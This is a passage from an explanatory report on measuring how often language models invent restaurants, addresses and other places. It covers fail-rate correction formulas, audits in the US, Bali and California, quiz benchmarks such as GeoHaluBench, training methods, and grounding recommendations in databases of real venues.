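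Database providers try to detect closures automatically. Foursquare's *Introducing our improved “Closed” model* describes a system that uses evidence such as directory entries, recent photos and the absence of visits to estimate whether a place has closed. The system found almost 700,000 additional closed restaurants in the US that a checking program could previously have accepted as open. An earlier system gave the same score to closed places and places that had never been real, so a researcher could not have used it to tell outdated recommendations from invented ones. The current open database has separate "closed" and "doesnt_exist" flags, but Foursquare describes both as suspicions that need confirmation.

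Overture Maps gives records a confidence score from 0 to 1 for whether the place exists, with 0 reserved for places that have certainly closed. A study that accepted only high-scoring records would exclude some outdated and fake listings, but it would also miss some real places, such as cafés with little supporting evidence.

### Correcting the fail rate

Researchers can correct a fail rate if they know how often the check misses real places and how often it matches invented ones. Let u be the fraction of generated names that go unmatched, h the fraction that are invented, R the probability that the check finds a match for a real place, and F the probability that it finds one for an invented place. Gaps in the database and missed matches lower R, while fake listings and false matches raise F.

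Unmatched names come from two groups. Invented places make up h of all names, and a fraction 1 − F of them have no match. Real places make up 1 − h, and a fraction 1 − R of them have no match. Therefore

u = h(1 − F) + (1 − h)(1 − R)

Multiplying out gives u = (1 − R) + h(R − F), and solving for h gives

h = (u − (1 − R))/(R − F)

The correction subtracts the failures that would occur even if every name were real, then scales up the rest because some invented names pass the check. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes errors.

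Suppose that 20% of the names are unmatched, that the check finds 85% of real places, and that it wrongly accepts 5% of invented ones. Then

h = (0.20 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.0625

so 6.25% of the names are invented, less than a third of the fail rate. Out of 1,000 names, about 62 are invented, and 59 of these have no match. The other 141 unmatched names belong to real places. If a researcher picks an unmatched name at random, the chance that it is an invention is therefore only about 30%.

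The result is very sensitive to R. The table keeps u at 0.20 and F at 0.05.

| R | Invented share of all names | Invented share of unmatched names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −7.1% (impossible) | – |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 6.25% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 11.8% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 21.1% | 100% |

Near R = 0.85, an error of one percentage point in R changes the answer by about 1.2 points, while the same error in F changes it by less than 0.1. If the answer is negative, the check found more of the places than expected from R, so either R is too low for these names or chance has affected the sample.

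A value of R measured in one city can't safely be used in another, as the Brazilian survey shows. Its match rates for restaurants and bars can serve as values of R, since they reflect both Google's coverage and the matching. With the combined rate of 83.4%, a fail rate of 20% would mean that 4.3% of the names were invented. For the same fail rate, the match rate for Rio gives 11.2%, and the rate for Belo Horizonte gives a negative share, which is impossible.

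In the Bali audit, closed venues and those outside the two areas have a known explanation, so it makes sense to set them aside. That leaves about 1,359 unmatched mentions out of 12,287, or 11.1%. If almost none are inventions, as the audit concludes, the formula implies that the check finds about 89% of the real venues that assistants mention (R). If R is 95% and F is 0.05, 6.7% of the mentions, or about 830, are invented. The audit doesn't measure R precisely enough to rule out this difference of six percentage points, so it can't determine whether there is a single invented name or hundreds of invented mentions.

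To estimate R, researchers need a sample of places confirmed to exist by a source other than the reference database, such as a street survey. A sample drawn from the database would leave out every place the database lacks. The sample should also resemble the places that models name, with the same kinds of spellings and nicknames. A survey of every food stall in Ubud would give too low an R for assistants that mostly recommend well-known cafés. F is easier to measure because researchers can make up plausible names, confirm that no such places exist, and count how many the check accepts.

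Estimating R precisely takes a large sample of known real places. If the check finds 170 of 200, R is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 90%. With a fail rate of 20%, the invented share could then be anywhere from almost zero to 12%. Narrowing that range to 6.25% plus or minus two percentage points would take about 1,700 known places, even if F and the fail rate were known exactly.

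## How often models name places that cannot be found

The largest published check of restaurant names is the US audit by Chen and colleagues, who found no match for an average of 31.1% of the names. They don't report how often their matcher misses a real restaurant, so the correction formula can't turn this rate into a share of invented restaurants. But comparing the five models narrows the range of possible shares, because all five were given the same questions and checked with the same matcher.

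### Five models in 304 neighborhoods

Each model answered 97,280 questions in each of two experiments, one question per neighborhood for each of the 320 user profiles. One experiment was closed-book, and the other provided a list of real restaurants. Across both, the five models answered 972,800 questions. In the closed-book experiment alone, they were asked for almost 4.9 million names.

The closed-book prompt ended with "Return names only, one per line, with no extra text," so the models couldn't mark any of the ten names as doubtful. They might do better in a conversation where they can.

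| Model | Unmatched names |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% |

The figure for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, follows from the other four if 31.1% is the simple average of all five. The average depends heavily on which models are included. The first version of the paper covered three older models and reported 36.8%. The average also depends on the mix of cities, since Houston and Chicago have 165 of the 304 neighborhoods and New York has 71. It is an average over neighborhoods, not over people asking for restaurants.

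Newer models had lower fail rates. GPT-6 Luna's rate is 10.9 percentage points (about 31%) below GPT-4o-mini's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's is 8.2 points (about 26%) below Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Chen and colleagues count each name once per neighborhood, so a model that gives all 320 users much the same answer produces fewer rare names, which are the most likely to lack a match. If the newer models repeat themselves more, that explains some of the improvement. However, the check could also understate the improvement, because its reference database dates from 2024. A newer model is more likely to know a restaurant that opened in 2025, which the check would count as a failure.

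The differences between models also give a rough lower limit on real errors. Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash made no mistakes at all, so that every one of its unmatched names belonged to a real restaurant nearby. The check would then miss 23.5% of real restaurants. If it missed the same share of GPT-4o-mini's real restaurants and never accepted a wrong name, the real share r of GPT-4o-mini's names would satisfy

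(1 − r) + 0.235 · r = 0.352

which gives r ≈ 0.85. On these assumptions, at least 15% of GPT-4o-mini's names, and about 23% of Llama's, belong to no restaurant in the search area. If the check missed no real restaurants, the figure for GPT-4o-mini would be the full 35.2%, and any false matches would raise it further. The lower limit fails if the matcher handles the two models' real restaurants differently, for example because the older model more often uses names that have since changed.

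### Which neighborhoods have the highest rates

In New York, GPT-4o-mini's fail rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose toward several neighborhoods in the outer boroughs. In Houston, it rose from the center outward. The pattern in Chicago resembled the divide between the North Side and the poorer South and West Sides, while the pattern in San Francisco was more scattered.

To find out what these neighborhoods have in common, Chen and colleagues ran a regression on the 286 neighborhoods with complete data, holding the city and the model constant. The table shows how much the unmatched rate changes when one feature is a standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. (The standard errors are too small for the unmatched rate itself to have been standardized, so the coefficients can be read as percentage points.)

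| Neighborhood feature | Change in unmatched rate |
|---|---|
| Visits to food venues within 5 km | −9.8 points |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 points |
| Median number of Yelp reviews per venue | −2.9 points |
| Population density | −1.3 points |
| Diversity of incomes | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Share of commuters who walk to work | +1.8 points |
| Median household income | +4.4 points |

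Visits have by far the strongest association. The predicted gap between a neighborhood one standard deviation below the average for visits and one a standard deviation above it is almost 20 points.

More surprisingly, among neighborhoods with similar levels of education, visits and reviews, the richer ones have more unmatched names. One possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues suggest, is that affluent, walkable neighborhoods have more private or niche restaurants, which residents know well but which leave few traces online. The coefficient doesn't mean that rich neighborhoods have more unmatched names overall, because income and education usually rise together and here they have opposite signs. A neighborhood one standard deviation above average on both would have a rate 0.9 points below the average, other things being equal.

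### Invented, missing from the database or across town

Models may invent more restaurants where they had less text to learn from, which would explain the pattern. But neighborhoods with few visits and reviews may also have poor records in the reference database, so the check could be failing to find real restaurants.

A third possibility, which the paper doesn't separate from these two, is that a model that has little information about a neighborhood may name famous restaurants elsewhere in the city. The check searches only within 5 km of the neighborhood's center, so it would count these as failures. That circle contains many of the country's best-known restaurants if the neighborhood is in Midtown Manhattan, but few if it is on Staten Island. Naming a restaurant outside the circle is still a mistake, since the prompt states the radius, but the restaurant is real and the user could travel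 to it. This kind of error would produce failure rates that rise from the center of Houston outward.

The measure of visits makes it harder to choose among these explanations. It adds up visits to all the food venues in the circle, so it is high where restaurants are popular or numerous. With more restaurants in the circle, a model has more chances to name a real one, and an invented name is more likely to resemble some record. Chen and colleagues control for the number of venues when they analyze which restaurants the models overlook, but not when they analyze unmatched names. The Yelp measure avoids this problem because it is a median per venue. Its association is much weaker than that of visits, though still clear.

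Some evidence points to gaps in the models' knowledge rather than gaps in the database. The newer models had lower fail rates against the same 2024 records, which missing records alone would not explain. Wang and colleagues also found that models make more errors about less represented regions on quiz questions with known answers, where a missing record can't cause a wrong answer. They compared regions rather than neighborhoods, so their result supports the general idea more than this particular pattern. The near-zero rate that Chen and colleagues measured with a list of real restaurants doesn't help here, because every name on the list came from the reference database and was bound to have a match.

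A better test could reuse the existing answers. Chen and colleagues estimated a single association with visits for all five models together, but estimating it separately for each model would show which explanation of the neighborhood pattern is closer to the truth. If missing records cause the pattern, it should be about as steep for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for Llama, because both are checked against the same incomplete records. If the models' limited knowledge causes it, the pattern should be flatter for the newer models, which have broader knowledge. Searching the whole city for the unmatched names would also show how many belong to real restaurants outside the circle.

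### What the Yelp comparison can and can't show

When Chen and colleagues repeated their check with 2026 listings, they added Yelp's data to the original records. A name now needed a match in only one of the two sources, so the fail rates could only fall or stay the same. The size of any fall would show how many unmatched names belonged to restaurants that Yelp lists but the older database lacks.

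The supplement shows the rates before and after as box plots but doesn't state the averages. The correlation of 0.986 reflects only the order of the neighborhoods, so it can't show how far the rates fell.

A high correlation is likely in any case because the enlarged database contains all the old records, so each new fail rate is the old one minus the share of names that only Yelp matched. Each data point also combines one neighborhood and one model, so part of the correlation comes from Llama doing worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash under either database. It would help to know the share of previously unmatched names that Yelp matched in rarely visited neighborhoods and in busy ones. A larger share in the rarely visited ones would mean that missing records account for some of the neighborhood pattern. Even then, Yelp is probably least complete where few people write reviews, so it would reveal only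 some of the gaps.

### Route stops in California

In November 2026, Elmahallawy and Eldawy published CRAFT, their route planner, and compared it with language models that planned routes from memory. They used 1,000 requests in Southern California, such as a drive with a stop at a pharmacy and then at a library. For the error analysis, they checked the name, address and type of every stop against Google Places.

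Their routes ran on a road network from OpenStreetMap, so they also recorded which stops were in its data. Stops that passed Google's check but were missing from OpenStreetMap made up 5–10% of all stops. The paper gives only this range, so the failure rates below, which are calculated by subtraction, are ranges too.

| Model | Correct and in OpenStreetMap | Correct but missing from OpenStreetMap | Failed the check |
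|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.8% | 5–10% | 38–43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5–10% | 30–35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.1% | 5–7% | 69–71% |

Between 8% and 14% of GPT-4.1's correct stops had no record in OpenStreetMap. A study that used OpenStreetMap alone would have counted these as failures and reported a fail rate of 40.1% for that model instead of 30–35%.

Addresses were the main problem. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, 69% of stops either had an address that Google couldn't confirm or were far from where the model had put them. No model gave the wrong type of place for more than 4.8% of stops. At least about 98% of gpt-oss-20b's stops were either correct or address failures, so most of the businesses it invented must be among the address failures, along with real pharmacies given a wrong street number. The breakdown doesn't separate the two, so the 69% is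 not a rate of invention.

The small model, gpt-oss-20b, returned no route for 453 of the 1,000 requests, though a valid route existed for 415 of those. The other two models declined one request each. So gpt-oss-20b had the worst failure rate even though it attempted only a little over half of the requests.

### Why an address is harder to get right than a name

A model can name any real restaurant in the area, but it must then give that restaurant's one correct address. Suppose that 85% of the places a model names are real and in the right area, and that it gives the correct address for 70% of those. Checking only the names gives a fail rate of 15%, while also requiring the correct address raises it to 1 − 0.85 · 0.70, or about 40%, for the same answers.

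The address matters most for chains, because only the address identifies the branch. A rule like that of Chen and colleagues would accept the name if the chain had any branch within 5 km. This matters for the California requests, many of which were for pharmacies, banks or supermarkets.

Models also seem to default to certain streets and house numbers when they give addresses. In *Stochastic Streets*, Fu, Campo-Nazareno and colleagues (2025) asked six models for random street addresses in Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris and Rome, 1,000 times for each model and city. The prompt told the models to make sure the address existed. Madrid has about 10,000 streets, but the models repeatedly chose a few of them. Some models also favored certain house numbers, such as 123, on many streets. In Madrid, the mapped addresses from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, were concentrated at number 123 on two major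 streets.

Fu and colleagues found that four of the five Madrid streets Qwen3-8B named most often were not on an official list from 2015. Some of the four exist as a "Plaza" or "Ronda" but not as a "Calle", so the model had put a real name with the wrong street type. The study checked only the most frequent streets, by hand, and doesn't give an overall fail rate. Asking for a random address is also an odd task, since it steers a model away from the streets it can name most reliably. Still, a model that makes up a street when asked for a real one could easily do the same when giving the address of a real restaurant.

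The stricter test is the right one when the user relies on the address. A navigation system that takes a wrong address from the model will send the driver to the wrong place even if the business exists, whereas a diner can look up the restaurant by name. The US audit's 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini measures a different ability from the similar 30–35% for GPT-4.1 in California.

### Why the US and Bali rates differ

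The US audit found 31.1% of names unmatched, and Pitenin found 12.1% unmatched in Bali. The lower rate in Bali may be due to web search, which the Bali assistants had and the US models did not, but the two studies also differ in nearly every other respect.

| | US audit | Bali audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar |
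| Access to information | Closed-book | Web search |
| Region | 304 neighborhoods in five large cities | Two compact tourist areas |
| Names per answer | Exactly ten | No fixed number; 5.6 on average |
| Reference database | SafeGraph and Foursquare, 2024 | Google Places, 2026, with 70 venues added by name |
| Matcher | Similarity of meaning, within 5 km | Similarity of spelling, plus 142 known variants |
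| Unit | Unique name in each neighborhood | Mention |
| Review of unmatched names | None reported | Web search for each name |
| Unmatched | 31.1% | 19.7% before the review, 12.1% after |

For comparison with the US, 19.7% is the fairer figure for Bali, because the American names had no comparable review. Pitenin's census still lowered that rate by including some venues only because an assistant had recommended them and a later Google search had found them, whereas the US database was complete before the models answered. Without these additions, the rate would be about 24%, if the 552 mentions of venues missing from the original census all belong to the main collection.

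The unit of counting could account for the rest. By the earlier formula, the US rate by mention would equal Bali's 19.7% if matched names recurred, on average, only 1.8 times as often as unmatched ones, and would be 12.1% if they recurred 3.3 times as often. A ratio of 3 would not be surprising in the US data, given how often matched venues recurred in Bali and that the 320 questions about each neighborhood differed only in the description of the user. So the closed-book models in the United States may well have had a lower fail rate by mention than the assistants with web search in Bali.

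Web search could still be useful in that case, because it can lead an assistant to obscure but real venues that are harder to match, which raises the fail rate without adding any invented places. Region also matters because Canggu and Ubud are full of cafés that travel blogs cover in English, so the model has far more to draw on than it does for a residential district of Houston. An assistant that may stop after five or six names also doesn't have to come up with more to reach ten.

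The easiest next step is to recount the existing US answers by mention, which requires no new questions. One experiment could then separate the effect of web search from that of region. It would put the same questions about the two Balinese areas and a set of American neighborhoods to the same models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without web search. The questions would not specify how many places to name. One matcher would check all the answers against Google Places in the same week, without adding venues that the models had named.

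Comparing answers with and without search in the same area would then show the effect of search there, and comparing areas under the same conditions would show the effect of region. Chen and colleagues' run of GPT-6 Luna with web search provides part of this comparison for the United States, but for only one model. People would also have to investigate a sample of unmatched names from each combination of region and search setting. With 200 names from each, the estimated share that are real would have a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points.

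### Models and regions without good measurements

No published fail rate appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the most recent models in the studies above, and neither is its developer's best. Elmahallawy and Eldawy found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-4.1 on their requests, so they kept the cheaper model. They don't report GPT-5.5's results stop by stop, so we can infer little about how often it gets a name or an address wrong. Stronger models probably do better still from memory, since GPT-6 Luna improved on GPT-4o-mini, but we can't estimate how much better from that improvement.

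The studies also cover little of the world. Outside the United States and China, only the Bali audit gives a fail rate for named venues, and Bali's tourist areas are hardly typical of Indonesia, let alone of Africa or Latin America. For Europe, Fu and colleagues cover only a handful of streets. No independent study appears to have checked restaurant names from current models in European, African or Latin American cities.

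Companies have tested more widely. Voygr's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* used 345 prompts about more than 50 cities on six continents and checked every recommended place against Google Search and Google Maps. It compared four assistants with and without web search, which would give eight evaluations per prompt. The reported total of 2,415 is seven per prompt, so one assistant presumably ran in only one of the two settings. The prompts also ask about opening hours, routes and table bookings, so an overall score would mix several abilities. They average at most about seven per city, too few to give a precise rate for any one city. Voygr publishes its geographic breakdown only in the full report, which readers have to request.

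Even within the United States, the large audit covers only big cities. Near Media, a publication on local search, describes a test by the software company Birdeye that also included suburban and rural Illinois. Birdeye ran 2,400 "near me" prompts about dentists, healthcare, restaurants and self-storage on Google, Bing, Yelp and six AI assistants. Unlike the search engines, the assistants returned made-up listings, closed businesses and businesses too far away. DeepSeek did worst, and ChatGPT came close to Yelp. The ranking combines accuracy with relevance and distance, so it doesn't show how often each assistant invented a business. The neighborhood pattern in the US audit would predict the highest fail rates in rural areas, but no published rate for those areas counts only whether the named places exist.

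## Testing knowledge of places with questions built from a map database

When a model writes names freely, a checker can't always tell an invented café from a real one that the database lacks. A quiz reduces this problem by starting from the database. Researchers pick a place, write a question that its record answers, and count how often models answer correctly. They don't have to extract names or choose a matching rule. A quiz can also test for omissions, which a check of the model's own list can't find.

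### From map records to a question

Wang and colleagues, who published the made-up "Silver Spoon Cafe", built such a quiz, GeoHaluBench, in 2025. They first combined OpenStreetMap and Foursquare records in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entries. The entries are places of interest, areas and roads. The links record which area a place lies in, which places are near each other, which areas are near each other, which roads an area connects to, and which roads intersect. Places also have an address and a category, areas have a size and a land use, and roads have a length. Foursquare's open database covers only places, so the roads and areas presumably come from OpenStreetMap.

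Each city has 2,100 questions. The published scores imply that about 600 concern existence, 1,250 relations and 250 attributes.

In the paper's example, the question is which option is a point of interest in Beijing. The program starts with a real place from the graph, Haidian Library. Llama 3.1 405B receives a list of real names and writes five new ones that should sound realistic but not be real. The program discards any that are in the graph, and one of the remaining names, Silver Spoon Cafe, becomes the second option. The last option is "None of the other options", and the model under test must reply with a letter.

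Choosing the library is correct. Choosing the café counts as fabrication, because the model has accepted a place that supposedly doesn't exist, and choosing "none" counts as omission, because it has rejected a real one. Questions about relations work the same way, but with a false link instead of an invented name. In questions about attributes, the wrong options differ clearly from the true value, such as a road length that is far too long, and choosing one counts as attribute confusion.

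### The Beijing results

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now history. These are some of them.

| Model | Existence | Relations | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (best) | 47.7% | 49.4% | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 43.4% | 46.8% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.0% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.8% | 42.2% | 44.8% | 41.3% |
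| Random guessing | 41.0% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 28.7% | 19.2% | 32.8% | 26.9% |

Two models scored below chance overall, and ten of the 19 did so on existence. The existence score depends on how readily a model picks a name as well as on its knowledge of places. In the design that Wang and colleagues describe, "none" is always a wrong answer, so a model that chooses it whenever it recognizes neither name does worse than a random guesser. Guessing between the two names every time would get about half of the existence questions right, which is better than Gemini's 47.7%.

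Omission exceeded fabrication by more than Wang and colleagues had expected, and they concluded that errors come mainly from missing knowledge rather than a tendency to make things up. But the finding is weak evidence about how often models invent places in free text, because a model that recognizes neither name in the quiz can answer "none", which counts as an omission. If a user asked the same model for ten cafés in the same district, it might invent some.

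Llama models were more likely to fabricate than the others. This may simply be because a Llama model wrote the invented names, making them unusually plausible to other Llama models.

Wang and colleagues also infer that a model that chooses the Silver Spoon Cafe "believes" it exists. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers replaced the correct answers to general and medical questions with "none of the above", most models chose it less than half the time, apparently because they settled for the least wrong option. How often models do this depends on the wrong options they are given. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, correctly chose "none" for 93–100% of lists of random wrong options, but for only 7–37% of lists built from court cases.

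Wang and colleagues ran the quiz in five more cities and concluded that models know less about underrepresented ones, but their scores give this little support. For the seven models with published results in all six cities, average accuracy was 46% in New York, 42% in Beijing and in Sucre, Bolivia, 40–41% in Kabul and Cairo, and just under 40% in London. The quiz is therefore poor evidence that gaps in the models' knowledge explain the neighborhood pattern in the US audit.

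### Allowing the model to abstain

In a second version of the quiz, Wang and colleagues added the option "Cannot Determine". Abstaining scored no points, so models that often abstained fell in the ranking. In detailed scores that appear to come from this version, Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from 50.3% to 37.6%, and Mistral Small from 26.9% to 5.5%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the test, stays at about 42% and moves into first place, probably because it hardly ever abstained.

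A score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer would reward caution. A model with 40 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions would score 20, while one with 45 correct and 55 wrong would score −10, even though the second model is ahead on accuracy alone.

Whether a model abstains also depends on how the question is worded. *PhantomBench* contains more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, including events and places, and models answer in their own words. Six widely used open-weight models treated a made-up concept as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model tested, treated a made-up name as real in 9.0% of answers when asked whether it existed and 27.7% when asked for a location. Travelers usually ask questions that assume the place exists, such as how to get to Weldborough Hot Springs.

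The models that most often declined to describe made-up concepts also declined more often to describe real ones. In a hand-checked sample of 64 refusals, 17% included a false statement about something related.

### Problems with the invented and the real names

GeoHaluBench treats a name as invented if it is missing from the graph, but if the database lacks real places, some of these names could belong to actual cafés. The paper doesn't estimate how many. *PhantomBench* searched for each of its made-up names in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and a later web search for a sample of them still suggested that 4.6% existed. A similar share would change GeoHaluBench's scores only slightly in Beijing, but the share could be much larger in a city with sparse map data.

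Real names can also reveal the correct answer. Haidian is a district of Beijing, so a model could pick Haidian Library without having encountered the library.

Even with perfect labels, recognizing a name is different from producing one. In New York, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on existence questions, at 58.0% and 57.7%, but in the restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues, Llama's fail rate was about six percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The comparison is loose because the quiz also includes areas and roads and the audit covers five cities. Still, results on the two tasks should differ, because the quiz samples places from a database, many of them obscure, while a model making recommendations can stick to places it names more reliably. An existence score of 58% therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the model's recommendations would be invented.

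### Newer tests with open answers

In *GeoBenchLLM*, Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks for relying on multiple choice and yes/no questions. Their 421,041 questions also include open-ended ones. On a set of 87 questions that asked for coordinates, accuracy was 1% for the smallest Qwen3 model, 39% for one with eight billion parameters (both without extended reasoning) and 72% for gpt-oss-120b. This is only one set, but larger models did better, as expected, whereas in GeoHaluBench a model with half a billion parameters beat one with 405 billion.

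The most recent test is much harder. In November 2026, *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked 70 such questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana, with answers computed from OpenStreetMap. One asks which pharmacies lie in a given rectangle. Others ask for a place's coordinates to within 50 meters. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4% and GPT-6 Luna 3.1%. Increasing GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score only to 4.3%.

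GPT-6 Luna did far better in the US audit, which asked only for names, not exact locations. The size of the city may explain part of the gap, and ten questions per task are too few for a precise score.

Neither test focuses on places that don't exist. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) comes closer, with 3,589 questions based on false premises, such as a request for a kind of place that a region doesn't have. The right response is to decline or return an empty list, as it would have been for a request for hot springs in Weldborough.

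### Training a model to make fewer errors

Wang and colleagues also used their graph to train models. Their method, DynamicKTO, is a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers labeled good or bad. One training question asks for the category of a ramen restaurant in Beijing. "Noodle restaurant" carries the label "factual" and "fast food restaurant" the label "hallucination". For an answer y to a question x, the method calculates

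r = ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer and π₀ is the probability before training. Leaving out constant weights, the value of the answer is

v = σ(β(r − z)) if it is factual, and v = σ(β(z − r)) if it is false

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and z measures how far the model has moved from its original behavior overall. Training increases v, which makes factual answers more likely and false ones less likely.

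β sets how soon the reward levels off. For a factual answer, v reaches 0.9 at r − z = 4.4 if β is 0.5, but not until 22 if β is 0.1, so a low β lets the model move much further from its original answers. Ordinary KTO uses the same β throughout, whereas DynamicKTO uses 0.1 for existence, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes, because the untrained model was worst at telling true from false on existence and best on attributes.

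The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the Beijing quiz with the option to abstain. ORPO is another published training method.

| Training | Existence | Relations | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| KTO, best fixed β | 43.3% | 39.1% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| ORPO | 43.8% | 43.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| DynamicKTO | 57.2% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 48.6% |

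The reported gain of 29.6% is relative to the best KTO result, or 11.1 percentage points. The gain over ORPO is 7.3 points. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%, while it fell by one point or less with KTO and ORPO.

The model clearly got better at the quiz, but it could have done so without learning to avoid invented places in free text. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the invented names for both training and testing, so the smaller model may have learned to recognize the larger model's style. It may also have learned to avoid the answer "none", which would by itself bring the existence score to about 50%. No training item was identical to a test question, but the same places could appear in both. A better test would use another city and invented names from another source, then ask the trained model for ten restaurants and measure the fail rate.

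An earlier experiment did check free-text recommendations. *LAMP* (Balsebre, Huang and Cong, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conversations about 18,390 places in Singapore. Experts then wrote 50 requests and checked whether the suggested places existed. The share of real places rose from 12% before training to 86% after. A version trained only on requests that a nearby place could satisfy reached 76%, and tended to invent a place close to the user when it had no real one to offer. The two versions differ by only five answers, which could be chance, but the improvement over the original model is far too large for that.

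This shows that training can greatly reduce how often a model invents details about places in its training data, but not that the model will do better elsewhere. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models on Airbnb descriptions from parts of Los Angeles and London and tested them on the parts they had left out. The method of entering coordinates that worked best for recalling trained locations was not the best for new areas. A model can sometimes infer from neighboring listings that an apartment is near the beach, but it can't infer the name of a café on the next street.

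Teaching a model more places can also damage its other abilities. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, trained a small model on OpenStreetMap facts about 14 small cities, with code numbers in place of the names. They varied how many parameters the training could adjust. With the fewest adjustable parameters, the model correctly answered 79% of reworded questions about the trained facts and kept 97.5% of its average score on five unrelated benchmarks. With four times as many, it correctly answered 95% of the questions but kept only 73% of its benchmark score. A developer would face this trade-off at every update, and between updates the model would lack information about newly opened places.

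## Making the model choose from real places

A developer can keep places in a database and let the model choose among them, instead of teaching the model more places. The developer can then update the database every day without retraining the model. To restrict the model to real places, the developer can put a list of them in the prompt or block every output that isn't the identifier of a real place. The developer can also have the model translate the request into a structured query and let ordinary software choose the places.

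### How ITINERA builds its candidate list

A prompt can't hold every café in Shanghai, so the system has to find a few dozen suitable places before the model chooses. In ITINERA, the city-walk planner by Tang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 first splits the request into parts. For each part, it records what the user wants and doesn't want, and whether the part names a specific place. In one example, a visitor wants to start at Sinan Mansions in Shanghai and then do something fun nearby, away from crowds. The first part is "Sinan Mansions", marked as a must-see and the starting point. The second lists "fun places near Sinan Mansions" as a like and "crowded" as a dislike.

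The split matters because the next step compares embeddings, and the embedding of "not crowded" may be close to that of "crowded". For each part, the program retrieves the k places whose records are most similar to the like, then reorders them by

score = similarity to the like − similarity to the dislike

Suppose a shopping street has similarities of 0.84 to "fun places near Sinan Mansions" and 0.80 to "crowded", while a small museum has 0.80 and 0.71. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the street 0.04 and the museum 0.09, so the museum moves ahead. A place outside the first k isn't reconsidered, however quiet it is. The program then adds up each place's scores across all parts of the request and gives must-see places a very large score to keep them in. A part without a dislike has nothing to subtract, so its places may outrank the others in the total.

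Ordinary software then groups places that are close together, keeps the groups with the highest total scores, and finds a short route through them. Finally, GPT-4 receives the candidates in route order and picks as many as fit into the available time. The prompt requires it to choose only from the list, include at most two cafés and bars, and put bars at the end.

Tang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for Shanghai. The first column of figures is the share of places in the travel agency's itinerary that the generated one also included, and the second is the extra distance per place compared with the shortest possible route.

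| Version | Places in common | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with step-by-step prompt, no database | 18.4% | 258 m |
| The same with database and retrieval | 34.2% | 240 m |
| ITINERA without splitting the request | 22.6% | 35 m |
| ITINERA without route optimization | 32.8% | 242 m |
| Full ITINERA | 31.4% | 86 m |

The database almost doubled the overlap with the agency's itineraries, and the route step shortened the walk but slightly reduced the overlap. The comparison favors the versions with a database, because the candidates came from the same dataset as the agency's itineraries. GPT-4 on its own could name an equally good bookshop that wouldn't count toward the overlap.

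A model told to choose only from the list can still write another name, as GPT-4o did in its plans for Philadelphia, but a simple program can guarantee that only listed places appear. ITINERA's output gives each stop's number in the candidate list, so the program can reject any number that isn't there and print the name from the database instead of the model's text.

Even then, only the name and location come from a record. To build the database, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each place from a social media post, and its prompt let it add its own knowledge where the post had too little information. GPT-4 then wrote the reasons for visiting. The description of a real garden could therefore include a tea house that doesn't exist, and because retrieval uses the descriptions, the system could select the garden because of that tea house.

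### One hundred real restaurants

The US audit by Chen and colleagues tested candidate lists on a much larger scale, without the retrieval step. For each of the 304 neighborhoods, they drew 100 food venues at random from those within 5 km of the center. They gave the model the venues' names and addresses and told it to recommend exactly ten of them for the given user, and no others. The share of unmatched names fell from 31.1% in the closed-book experiment to 0.0%, and both ends of the 95% interval also round to zero.

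The Philadelphia task was harder, which may explain why its plans went outside the supplied data more often. The models had to compose whole trips from hundreds of businesses, while here they only had to copy ten lines out of 100. A developer who supplies a short list should therefore see very few invented names, even from a small model such as GPT-4o-mini.

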